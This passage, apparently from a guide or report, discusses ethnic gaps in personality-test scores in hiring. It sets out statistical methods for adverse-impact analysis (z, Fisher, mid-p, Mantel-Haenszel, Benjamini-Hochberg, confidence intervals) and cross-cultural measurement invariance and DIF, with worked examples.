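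There are good reasons to be cautious about these counts. McGee and McGee did not design the experiment to study race, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Only 31 white students saw the advertisement for an extravert, so the East Asian gap for that advertisement has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.4. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, they found racial differences in faking in 10 of 30 comparisons, more than chance would produce but still a minority. A $25 bonus is also a poor substitute for a job. White students won the bonus more often, but the intelligence test counted towards it too, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of personality scores.

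East Asian students in the experiment scored slightly lower on agreeableness than white students at baseline, when nothing was at stake, whereas Foldes and colleagues found that Asian people scored 0.63 higher. Whatever the reason for the difference, a result from one Canadian university is unlikely to hold for Asian applicants everywhere.

The closest study of actual applicants, by Isaacson and colleagues (2009) and summarised by McGee and McGee, found that Black and white applicants faked to the same extent. It compared people who had answered a conscientiousness questionnaire both in a job application and for research. This is better evidence about applicants' motives than a laboratory study that offers a bonus can provide, but it covers only one trait and doesn't compare Asian and white applicants. The study also didn't report the groups' average scores under honest conditions, so readers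 can't tell whether one group had more room to improve. The Canadian study doesn't directly contradict this finding, because its sample was largely East Asian and its results can't isolate Black students. It seems reasonable to conclude that faking can create ethnic gaps, and that nobody yet knows how often it does so in real hiring.

### A retailer that switched to testing

Autor and Scarborough's study, whose final version appeared in 2008, provides little evidence about who fakes, but it follows actual hiring at a large retailer. The retailer's stores adopted a computerised personality test at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare workers hired before and after the switch at the same store, and use stores that had not yet switched to account for changes in the economy. They found that average and median tenure were at least 10% higher among workers hired with the test.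 The gain was similar for minority and white workers.

The rise in tenure makes it unlikely that minority hiring held steady simply because managers ignored the test. If managers had already allowed for the average differences between groups, as Autor and Scarborough argue, the test would help them choose better individuals *within* each group. They would hire some different Black applicants and some different white applicants, but roughly as many of each as before.

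If managers had expected no difference between the groups, the test would have led them to hire fewer minority applicants, whose scores were lower. But it would have helped minority applicants if managers had been more pessimistic about them than the scores warranted.

This explanation raises a legal concern about the old process. A manager who marks down an applicant because of her group's average is treating her differently because of her race, which is disparate treatment even if the average is accurate. The finding is also hard to extend to firms that automatically reject everyone below a cut-off, since the retailer's managers still made the decisions. McGee and McGee argue that evidence from one firm can't settle the matter, because applicants and the information they have differ from one employer to another. The EEOC considered adverse impact probable at Best Buy, another retailer that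 used personality tests.

### Where the gaps might come from

Researchers know much more about the size of these gaps than about their causes. One cause may be that groups have different ideas of a good personality. McGee and McGee cite Ryan and colleagues (2021), who found that people in Confucian Asian and South Asian cultures consider different traits desirable than people in Germanic and Eastern European cultures do. An applicant who thinks it boastful or odd to claim extreme self-confidence may score lower than one who thinks employers expect it.

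The Canadian experiment partly supports this idea. Most of the racial gaps under incentives occurred when the advertisement gave no cue about personality or, unusually, called for an introvert, which is when applicants have to rely on their own assumptions. Knowledge of the job could work the same way. Applicants whose relatives and friends have worked in client services can guess what the employer wants, but others may not be able to. McGee and McGee suggest that employers state plainly what they are looking for. That might well help, but the large gap in agreeableness appeared under the advertisement with the clearest cue. That cue covered only extraversion, so students still had to guess about the other traits.

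In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, published in 2024, McGee and McGee found little evidence that some people scored higher under incentives because they were more willing or better able to deceive. Intelligence, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), concern with making a good impression, and willingness to lie explained little of the variation in these scores. That analysis was not about race, but it gives no support to the idea that white students gained more because they were less honest.

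Some of the gap may come from the questionnaire itself, if translation or answering habits make groups with the same traits score differently. The groups may also differ in the traits themselves because of upbringing, circumstances or migration. Migrants are rarely a random sample of their home population, and their children grow up under different conditions. Evidence on this is better for ability than for personality. Pesta and colleagues (2023), cited in the British meta-analysis, compared 16 ethnic groups in Britain and found that a group's average ability score had a correlation of 0.93 with school achievement in its region of origin. The correlation fell to 0.77 among people born in Britain or fluent in English, and the ability gaps for Black and Asian Britons were substantially smaller among those born in the country.

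A correlation across 16 group averages can't separate the effects of schooling from those of discrimination, poverty or who chose to migrate, and personality may not follow the same pattern. But if gaps can shrink that much between migrants and people born in the country, an average from one generation of applicants may not hold for the next. Foldes and colleagues' data are at least eighteen years old.

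## Statistical tests for unequal selection rates

An employer can check its own process by comparing the pass rates of different groups, but these will usually differ somewhat by chance even when the groups are equally likely to pass. Suppose 100 of 200 white applicants and 38 of 100 Black applicants pass a test. The pass rates are 50% and 38%, so the impact ratio is 0.76. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, analysts calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups had the same chance of passing. By convention, a gap with a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

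The probability that a gap in selection rates arose by chance depends partly on how common real gaps are among the tests that people check. A p-value does not account for this, but it is often mistaken for that probability. Morgan (2010) makes this mistake in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, a guide from the consultancy DCI, by reading a value below 0.05 as a 95% probability that chance alone did not produce the result.

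### Three tests of the same result

The pooled z test divides the difference in pass rates by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance would typically produce. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the pass rate for everyone together, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

In the example p is 138/300, or 0.46, the standard error is 0.061, and z is 1.97. Anything beyond 1.96 in either direction has a p-value below 0.05, and here the p-value is 0.049, so the gap is just significant. If one more Black applicant had passed, the impact ratio would be 0.78, z would be 1.80 and the p-value 0.07. A single decision therefore changes the verdict. (The chi-squared test, which many analysts use instead, gives the same p-value, because its statistic is z squared.)

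Raghavan and Kim report that different courts have used significance cut-offs of 10%, 5% and 1%. In a 2020 rule, OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversaw federal contractors, accepted either a z above 2 or a p-value below 0.05. The example meets only the p-value standard.

The z test assumes that one applicant's result doesn't affect another's, and that there are enough applicants for z to follow a bell curve. A common rule of thumb is that there are enough if, were both groups to pass at the same rate, the expected number of people in each cell of the table (white passes, white fails, Black passes, Black fails) would be at least 5. *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2017) discusses rules of this kind.

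Fisher's exact test avoids the bell curve by counting possibilities. Imagine handing out the 138 passes at random among the 300 applicants. The probability that exactly k of them go to Black applicants is

P(k) = C(100, k) × C(200, 138 − k) ÷ C(300, 138)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. On average 46 passes would go to Black applicants, and the probability of 38 or fewer is 0.032. A two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one. These are the results with 55 or more Black passes, and their probability is 0.018. The p-value is the sum, 0.051, so by Fisher's test the gap isn't significant.

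The mid-p correction counts only half the probability of the observed result. The probability of exactly 38 Black passes is 0.014, so the correction subtracts 0.007 and the p-value falls to 0.044. Some analysts calculate a two-sided p-value by doubling the smaller tail instead of adding the probabilities of unlikely results in the other tail, which gives a different p-value again.

| Test | Adding unlikely results on the other side | Doubling the smaller tail |
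|---|---|---|
| Pooled z | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Fisher's exact | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| Mid-p | 0.044 | 0.0504 |

An analyst who chose among these tests after seeing the results could report whichever conclusion the client preferred. The difference between p-values of 0.044 and 0.051 is negligible in practice and does not justify treating one as proof of a problem and the other as proof that there is none.

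The tests disagree much more in small samples. Suppose 8 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants pass. The z test gives a p-value of 0.025 and Fisher's test gives 0.070. With so few people, only a few results are possible, and the p-value moves in large jumps. If 11 of the 20 still pass but only 2 of them are Black, Fisher's p-value drops to 0.005, and no value in between is possible. A rule that flags results below 0.05 would then give a false alarm only about 0.5% of the time, not the intended 5%. Statisticians call such a test conservative. The mid-p correction offsets much of this, which is why a statistics guide from The BMJ recommends it, but it doesn't guarantee that false alarms will stay below 5%. Morgan expects the uncorrected Fisher test to produce the fewest false positives in most situations.

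There is also a long-running argument about whether Fisher's test suits hiring data. The test treats both the number of applicants in each group and the total number of passes as known in advance. This assumption fits an employer filling 20 vacancies from a closed list, but it fits poorly when an assessment has a fixed pass mark, because nobody knows beforehand how many people will pass. The software vendor Mitratech considers the assumption rarely met in practice and cites *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) for the same view.

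Choosing the right test can't make up for having too few applicants. Collins and Morris compared several tests on small samples and found that significance testing had limited value because it had little power to detect a real gap. If the true pass rates were 50% and 38%, the z test would detect the gap about 50% of the time with 200 white and 100 Black applicants. It would detect it about 10% of the time with 20 and 10 applicants, and about 98% of the time with 800 and 400.

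### False alarms from the four-fifths rule

According to an outline of *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006), the advisory committee that first suggested the four-fifths rule thought statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the people responsible for enforcement. The EEOC then adopted the rule without any formal study of how it behaved.

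Roth and colleagues studied this by simulation. In the first part, they drew majority and minority applicants from identical populations, so every violation of the rule was a false alarm. The simulated employers selected people in two stages from pools of 200, 400 or 2,000. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and selection rates of 30% or 10%, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time.

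The rate is so high because the result depends on very few people. If an employer hires 20 of 200 applicants at random, and 24 of the 200 are Black, two Black hires satisfy the rule, but there is a 27% chance that the employer hires only one Black applicant or none.

Roth and colleagues then counted a violation only if it was also statistically significant, using Fisher's test for the two smaller pool sizes and a chi-squared test for the largest. This eliminated many of the false alarms. In the smaller pools, Fisher's test limits the combined rule's false alarms to at most 5% when the groups don't differ. But requiring significance also reduces the power to detect real differences. If the employer with 24 Black applicants hired none of them, the result still wouldn't be significant, because that happens by chance 6.7% of the time.

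In the second part of the study, the groups did differ, by amounts typical of published research. Employers that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the four-fifths rule in about 75% of cases. Also requiring statistical significance reduced violations here too, but because the gaps were real, each violation it removed was a real difference that went undetected. The study gives good reason not to use the four-fifths rule alone in small applicant pools, but weaker reason to dismiss a low ratio because it isn't significant.

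### Large samples and the size of the gap

With enough applicants, even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 4,800 of 10,000 Black applicants pass. The rates are 50% and 48%, the impact ratio is 0.96, and z is 2.83, with a p-value of 0.005. The gap is much smaller than in the first example, but the statistical evidence for it is much stronger. Vendors that process millions of applications will find that almost any difference is significant.

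Analysts therefore also assess practical significance, meaning whether the gap is large enough to matter. The table applies the usual measures to both examples.

| Measure | 300 applicants (50% and 38%) | 20,000 applicants (50% and 48%) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.57 to 1.01 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Difference in pass rates | 12 points | 2 points |
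| Odds ratio | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Shortfall against the white pass rate | 12 people | 200 people |
| Shortfall against the overall pass rate | 8 people | 100 people |

The odds of passing are the number who pass divided by the number who fail, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. For the first example it is (38/62) ÷ (100/100), or 0.61. Unlike the impact ratio, it describes passing and failing consistently, because the odds ratio for failing is 1 ÷ 0.61. But people misread it as an impact ratio, and the two are close only when few applicants pass.

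The shortfall is the number of additional Black applicants who would have passed under equal treatment, and it has two common definitions. If the employer could have passed everyone who was good enough, the natural comparison is with the white pass rate, which gives a shortfall of 12. If the number of places was fixed, each additional Black hire would have displaced a white one, and the comparison with the overall pass rate gives 8. Unlike the other measures, the shortfall grows with the number of applicants, so it best indicates how many people a gap affects but is a poor measure of how unequal the process is.

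OFCCP declined to define practical significance in its 2020 rule because researchers had not settled on a definition, but it published rough ranges for the impact ratio. It considered a ratio above 0.9 very unlikely to be practically significant, 0.8 to 0.9 unlikely, 0.7 to 0.8 likely, and below 0.7 very likely. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that authorized the office's work on race.

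Another check is to recalculate the results with one decision changed. In a version described by Roth and colleagues, the analyst assumes the employer picked one fewer majority applicant and one more minority applicant. In the first example, this gives 99 white and 39 Black passes, a ratio of 0.79 and a z of 1.72. The ratio still fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference in pass rates is no longer statistically significant.

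A confidence interval is more informative than any of these verdicts, because it gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The standard method works with the logarithm of the ratio. If x₁ of n₁ applicants pass in one group and x₂ of n₂ in the other, the 95% interval is

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

and the analyst then converts both ends back from logarithms. In the first example the interval runs from 0.57 to 1.01. It just includes 1, which means no gap, although the z test was just significant. The two methods use slightly different standard errors, and near the borderline that is enough to separate them.

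The interval also guards against reading "not significant" as "equal". A significance test can reject equality but can't confirm it, however much data is collected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this makes the loose use of "statistical significance" in New York City's bias audits problematic. An equivalence test is better suited to showing that pass rates are close. The analyst first decides how large a gap is tolerable, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* applies this method to medical models with a margin based on the four-fifths rule, but acknowledges strong criticism of using the rule that way.

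An employer can pass such a test only with a large number of applicants. If 50 of the 100 Black applicants had passed, matching the white rate, the 95% interval for the ratio would still run from 0.79 to 1.27.

### Pooling jobs, sites and years

Combining applicants from several jobs gives a larger sample, but it can hide a gap in selection rates or even reverse it. For example, an employer might use the same test for two jobs but set a lower pass mark for the warehouse job.

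| Job | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0.88 |
| Analyst | 90 of 300 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 1.35 |

Black applicants do worse in each job but better in the total because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get. This is called Simpson's paradox. Combining sites or years can also produce it, for example if the employer lowered the pass mark in the year it began recruiting more Black applicants. The paradox can occur with ordinary numbers if pass rates and applicant mixes vary together. A total for all of a vendor's clients is especially likely to hide gaps in individual jobs, as the total for the pymetrics games did.

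The Mantel-Haenszel method combines jobs without mixing their applicants. (Psychologists also use it to compare groups' answers to single questionnaire items.) The analyst works out how many Black applicants would be expected to pass in each job if passes went out at random within that job, and then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. For a job with B Black and W white applicants, N in all, of whom m pass:

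- expected Black passes: E = B × m ÷ N
- variance: V = B × W × m × (N − m) ÷ [N² × (N − 1)]
- test statistic over all jobs: z = (total actual passes − total of E) ÷ √(total of V)

In the warehouse, 290 of the 400 applicants pass, so 217.5 Black passes would be expected, and there are 210. For the analyst job, the expected number is 27.5 and the actual number is 20. Each job is 7.5 short, with a variance of 15.0, so the combined z is −15 ÷ √30, or −2.74, and the p-value is 0.006. The combined gap is statistically significant, although neither job's gap is significant on its own (p = 0.053 for each) and the simple total showed a gap in the opposite direction. A similar weighted average gives a common impact ratio of 0.82.

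The method works best when the gap has the same direction and roughly the same size in every job. If Black applicants do worse in one job and better in another, the differences can cancel, so the analyst should report the jobs separately. The method also assumes that applicants ended up in each job fairly. If a recruiter steers Black applicants towards the warehouse, comparing people only within jobs will not detect it.

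### Many comparisons and small groups

Testing each job separately makes false alarms more likely. If an employer has 20 jobs with no real gap in any of them, and tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the average share of flagged results that are false alarms to a chosen level, such as 5%. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with a limit of 0.05 × k ÷ (number of tests). The analyst then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, and flags it and every smaller one.

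With p-values of 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third is the largest p-value below its limit, so the procedure flags it and the two smaller ones, even though the second exceeds its own limit. Without correction, the first four would be flagged. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the correction reduced the share of positions with adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants, and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. The paper notes that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcement, since an agency can choose which positions to investigate. The number of other positions tested also matters little to someone applying for one job.

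Analyzing ethnicity and sex together can reveal a gap that neither category shows clearly on its own. Suppose women make up half of the 100 Black applicants and half of the 200 white applicants in the running example. Among men, 24 of 50 Black and 48 of 100 white applicants pass, which is 48% in both groups. Among women, 14 of 50 Black and 52 of 100 white applicants pass. The impact ratio for Black women against white women is 0.54, with a z of 2.79. The ethnic gap is entirely among women, yet comparing all women with all men shows little difference, with a ratio of 0.92.

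Dividing applicants further produces smaller groups and more comparisons. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how many members of a group of a given size must fail before the result can be significant, and some groups are too small for any result to be significant. If half of all applicants pass, the chance that four people all fail is 6%, so a group of four can't reach significance at the 5% level even in a one-sided test. It makes sense to report such a group as untestable and keep its records for next year.

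The results also depend on the reference group. The group with the highest selection rate may be very small and have done well by chance. If the example also included 18 Asian applicants, of whom 12 passed, the reference rate would rise from 50% to 67%. The ratio for Black applicants would fall to 0.57, and white applicants, at 0.75, would now fail the four-fifths rule too, although a z of 1.36 is weak evidence that they are at a disadvantage. Picking the highest rate after seeing the data generally exaggerates gaps, because it tends to select the luckiest group. Analysts can reduce this problem by setting a minimum size for the reference group in advance and by also reporting the comparison with the largest group.

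### Incomplete records

All of these calculations depend on who counts as an applicant, and people disagree about that. Suppose the 300 people in the example are those who finished the test, and another 20 white and 40 Black applicants started but gave up. If those 60 count as applicants who failed, the pass rates become 45% and 27%, and the ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.60. Counting only the finishers isolates the effect of the scoring, while counting everyone who started also captures the effects of a confusing interface, a test that runs badly on old phones, or instructions that some people found hard to read. Both figures are therefore worth having. When people apply several times, treating each application as a separate person overstates the sample size, particularly if the vendor reuses their old scores.

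Many applicants don't state their ethnicity. Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which used only self-reported race and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. The study therefore probably undercounted the positions with adverse impact. Missing answers distort an impact ratio little if the people who disclose are typical of their group, but they can distort it a lot if, for example, strong Black candidates are more willing to disclose than weak ones and white candidates show no such pattern.

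An analyst can gauge how much missing ethnicity data might matter by calculating the impact ratio for the two most extreme cases. Suppose 60 more people took the test in the example without stating their ethnicity, all of them were Black or white, and 12 passed. If the 12 who passed were white and the 48 who failed were Black, the impact ratio would be 0.49. If the 12 who passed were Black and the 48 who failed were white, it would be 1.11. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows that an analyst can conclude little from a ratio of 0.76 that leaves out a sixth of the applicants.

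The alternative is to infer ethnicity from names and addresses. One widely used American method starts with the share of people with a given surname in each group, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white one to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

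Errors in inferred ethnicity usually make a gap look smaller. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are really white, and a tenth of those labelled white are really Black, true pass rates of 50% for white applicants and 38% for Black applicants would appear as 48.8% and 40.4%. The ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.83 and satisfy the four-fifths rule. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to passing, which may well be false. A Black applicant in a mostly white suburb is more likely to be misclassified, and may also have had better schooling than average. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group is better than assigning everyone to their most likely group, but it doesn't remove the bias. Inferred ethnicity is useful for deciding whether to look further, but self-reports are much better evidence for anything that depends on the exact ratio.

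### A procedure for an analyst

1. Before looking at any results, write down who counts as an applicant, which groups and jobs to compare, the minimum size for a reference group, and which significance test to use.
2. For each job, tabulate applicants and passes by group, including people with no recorded ethnicity. Start with the whole hiring process. If it has an adverse impact, check each component, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) directs employers to do.
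3. Calculate the impact ratio with its confidence interval, the difference in pass rates, and the shortfall.
4. Use the z test if every expected count is at least 5, and Fisher's test or mid-p otherwise.
5. Combine jobs, sites or years with the Mantel-Haenszel method, after checking that the gaps mostly run in the same direction.
6. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the full set of comparisons, and report the uncorrected p-values next to the corrected verdicts.
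7. Repeat the main calculations with one decision changed, and with the missing ethnicities assigned in different ways.
8. Where the ratio is low and the interval is wide, say that the data can't settle the question, and combine them with later rounds of hiring.

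## Testing whether scores mean the same across cultures and predict equally well

A significant gap in pass rates doesn't show why one group scores lower. Its members may have less of the trait, or they may have as much of it but answer the questions differently. Psychologists investigate this by analysing the answers to individual questions and by comparing scores with later performance at work. Each check can miss problems, and a test can pass one and fail the other.

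### How culture can change an answer

A translated word can carry a judgement that the original lacked. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of 233 publications, give the example of "talkative", which questionnaires use as a sign of extraversion but which can have a negative meaning in Portuguese, Samoan or German. German extraverts may therefore be more reluctant than English ones to describe themselves as talkative. One study in India found the entire Kannada translation of the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, unsuitable for use.

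People also use the answer scale differently. Someone with an extreme response style picks "strongly agree" where an equally convinced person picks "agree", while someone with an acquiescent style tends to agree whatever the statement is. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* compared about 520 people from Western, South Asian, East Asian and South-East Asian cultures and found that culture accounted for 9% of the variation in extreme responding and 11% in acquiescent responding. By comparison, a gap of 0.20 in a trait score accounts for about 1%.

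If a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content adds 0.3 points to every answer, a ten-item scale gains 3 points when every item describes the high end of the trait. The total doesn't change when half the items describe the low end, such as "I leave things unfinished", and are reverse-scored. Research cited in *Clusters of cultures* found more of this tendency in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

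A tendency to choose extreme answers usually raises applicants' scores, because most applicants already answer on the favourable side of the scale. *The Impacts of Response Styles on Black-White Differences in Self-Esteem* analysed six large surveys of young Americans. Black respondents chose the extreme categories more often than white respondents, which may partly explain their higher average self-esteem scores. Response styles can therefore create score gaps that favour a minority group as well as hurt it.

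Applicants may also judge themselves against the people around them, so a punctual person in a very punctual town may think of herself as average. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, tested this with 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person rated their own independence and interdependence (roughly, how far they put the group first) three times: with no comparison specified, compared with most Japanese people, and compared with most North Americans.

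With no comparison specified, the two groups did not differ significantly in interdependence. The Japanese students rated themselves as more interdependent than the Canadians did when each group compared itself with the other culture, but as less interdependent when each compared itself with its own. The experiment shows that changing the comparison can hide or reverse a difference, although the scale measures values rather than the Big Five, and people who choose to live abroad are unusual.

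For conscientiousness, however, evidence suggests that people in different countries judge by similar standards. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries*, asked people to rate themselves and 30 fictional characters described in short sketches. Stricter standards in some countries would have produced lower ratings of the same characters there. The ratings were similar across countries, and adjusting for the small differences barely changed how the countries ranked.

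National averages of conscientiousness are still suspect. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that they did not match behavioural and demographic signs of the trait. Response style may be part of the reason. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used ratings of 30 fictional characters and found clear differences between countries in how much people favoured extreme or neutral answers. These differences correlated with the countries' average conscientiousness.

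Finally, cultures may disagree about which answer is desirable, though this seems less common than one might expect. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Ryan, Bradburn and colleagues (2021) had raters in 34 countries judge a large bank of personality items. They found few links between a society's practices and the desirability of characteristics. The exceptions were cooperativeness, sensitivity and assertiveness, which raters in Confucian Asia, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa considered more desirable than raters in most of Europe and Latin America did.

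People also differ in how favourably they describe themselves overall. Schimmack and Oishi (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality*, call this halo bias and found that it strongly influenced American answers to a 25-item Big Five questionnaire. After they corrected for it, Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower on neuroticism and agreeableness. The correction treats a tendency to score well on every trait as bias, so if one group really did have more favourable traits overall, it would remove that difference too.

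### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a trait get the same expected score whatever their group. The usual model for one questionnaire item is

x = τ + λη + ε

where x is the answer and η is the person's level of the trait. The loading λ is how much the expected answer rises with each unit of the trait, and the intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero. Everything else that affects the answer, including chance, goes into ε.

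Suppose the item is "I finish what I start", answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and η is measured in standard deviations from the average. If τ is 3.5 and λ is 0.6, the expected answer is 3.5 for an average person and 4.1 for someone one standard deviation above average. If τ is only 3.0 in another group and λ is the same, equally conscientious people there answer half a point lower on average.

Researchers test for invariance in stages, each adding a requirement to the one before.

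| Level | What must match across groups | What an employer can't do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | Treat the score as a measure of the same trait |
| Metric | The loadings λ | Assume that a one-point difference means the same amount of the trait in each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts τ | Compare group averages, or assume that one pass mark demands the same level of the trait from everyone |
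| Residual | The variance of ε | Assume that scores are equally precise |

Configural invariance can fail badly. *Personality traits across countries* describes research among illiterate indigenous farmers in the Amazon that found only two traits, resembling agreeableness and conscientiousness, instead of five. An openness score would have had no clear meaning for this group.

The standard method, multi-group factor analysis, fits the model to all groups at once. In the model, a group's average answer to an item is the intercept τ plus the loading λ times the group's average trait. The covariance of two items on the same trait is the product of their loadings times the variance of the trait. Software finds the values that best reproduce the observed averages and covariances. The analyst first lets the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then forces the loadings to be equal, then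 the intercepts as well, and checks at each step whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

At the scalar step, the groups can still differ in their average trait level. If every loading is 0.6 and one group averages half a standard deviation lower on the trait, its average answer should be 0.3 lower on every item. If eight items are 0.3 lower and two are 0.8 lower, no single difference in the trait average can explain both gaps, so the model fits worse. The analyst can then let the intercepts of those two items differ and keep the rest equal, which is called partial scalar invariance.

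A small failure of this kind can matter a good deal in hiring. Suppose two groups are equal in the trait, but bad wording makes one group score half a point low on each of two items in a ten-item test. That group's average total falls by one point, which is a spurious d of 0.2 if totals have a standard deviation of five. If only a tenth of the reference group passes, this difference is enough to make the test fail the four-fifths rule.

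The method can't detect a bias that affects every item in proportion to its loading. If members of a modest group rate themselves 0.3 too low on all ten items, the data look the same as if the group averaged half a standard deviation lower on the trait. The questionnaire would pass the test at the scalar level even though the bias is three times as large as in the previous example. Detecting this bias requires outside evidence, such as behaviour or ratings of fictional characters. A tendency to agree with items is easier to detect when a questionnaire includes reversed items, because it shifts scores on those items the other way.

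### Finding the items responsible

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares how people from two groups who have the same level of a trait answer a given item. It usually uses the total score to estimate the trait level. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) write in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that Scheuneman introduced the idea in 1979 for ability tests, with the rule that people of equal ability should be equally likely to answer an item correctly.

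The Mantel-Haenszel method, which also combines hiring results across jobs, tests whether an item works the same way across groups by comparing people whose total scores fall in the same band. In an invented example, 400 British and 400 German applicants take an extraversion test that includes the item "I am talkative".

| Total extraversion score | British applicants who agree | German applicants who agree | Odds ratio |
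|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 100 | 36 of 200 | 1.95 |
| Middle | 120 of 200 | 63 of 150 | 2.07 |
| High | 85 of 100 | 37 of 50 | 1.99 |

Overall, 59% of the British applicants agree, compared with 34% of the Germans. That comparison exaggerates the problem with the item, because more of the Germans have low total scores. Within each band, a and b are the numbers of British applicants who agree and disagree, c and d are the German numbers, and N is everyone in the band. The method combines the bands as

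common odds ratio = Σ(a × d ÷ N) ÷ Σ(b × c ÷ N)

which gives 53.6 ÷ 26.5, or 2.02. Among people with similar totals, the odds of agreeing are twice as high for British applicants. Without matching, the ratio would have been 2.76. The test statistic from the method gives a z of 4.4, so chance is a poor explanation. By a convention of the Educational Testing Service, an American test maker, an odds ratio above about 1.9 counts as large DIF.

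The total includes the suspect item and perhaps other faulty ones, so analysts usually remove the flagged items from the total, match people again and repeat the test. The real questionnaire has five answer options, so analysts would either merge the options into "agree" and "disagree", as in this example, or use a version of the method that compares average answers.

Logistic regression avoids the bands. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of agreeing:

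ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁ × total + b₂ × group + b₃ × (total × group)

If b₂ differs from zero and b₃ doesn't, the item is harder for one group to endorse at every level of the trait. If b₃ differs from zero, the gap between groups changes with the trait level. The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss this kind of DIF because opposite gaps among low and high scorers may cancel out.

Item response theory replaces the raw total with an estimate of the trait itself, θ, and fits a curve to each item. A common version is

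P(agree) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the trait level at which half of people agree, and a is how sharply the item separates people on either side of it. The analyst estimates a and b for each group and looks for differences. To put both groups on the same scale, some items must serve as anchors that are assumed to have no DIF, which is a little circular.

Response styles can distort the results of these methods. In simulations from *MIMIC approach to assessing differential item functioning* (Jin and Chen, 2019), conventional analyses flagged more sound items and missed more faulty ones when groups differed in extreme responding. The paper proposes a model that estimates this response style separately.

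DIF is harder to explain than to find. Imus, Schmitt and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Item Functioning in Biodata*, note that studies, mostly of ability tests, had found few easily interpreted differences. They examined whether unequal access to experiences could explain DIF in questions about applicants' backgrounds. For example, someone whose school had no debating club can't have led one.

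### What the studies find

Big Five scores are more comparable across ethnic groups within a country than across countries. Sheppard and colleagues collected most of the recent evidence, and the table shows some of it. The HEXACO adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to a list similar to the Big Five. The SAPI is a South African questionnaire based on descriptions of personality in the country's 11 official languages.

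| Test | Groups | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | European and Māori New Zealanders | Scalar |
| SAPI | Four ethnic groups in South Africa | Scalar |
| NEO-PI-R | European and Asian Americans | Partial scalar |
| NEO-PI-R | 23 cultures | Scalar, but only configural for openness |
| IPIP-NEO-120, in English | 12 countries | Scalar for emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness; metric for agreeableness and openness |
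| BFI-44 | 31 countries | Metric, except for emotional stability |
| HEXACO-PI-R | Speakers of 16 languages | Metric |

No questionnaire in the review achieved full scalar invariance across cultures, and Sheppard and colleagues advise against inferring differences in average personality from such scores. An employer that applies one pass mark in thirty countries relies on that kind of comparison. Openness is the most problematic trait. Very short tests also often perform poorly, and the ten-item BFI-10 had no support for invariance across countries. But when researchers used an algorithm to pick 15 items from the BFI-2, the shortened test achieved scalar invariance across France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the United States, with some loss of reliability.

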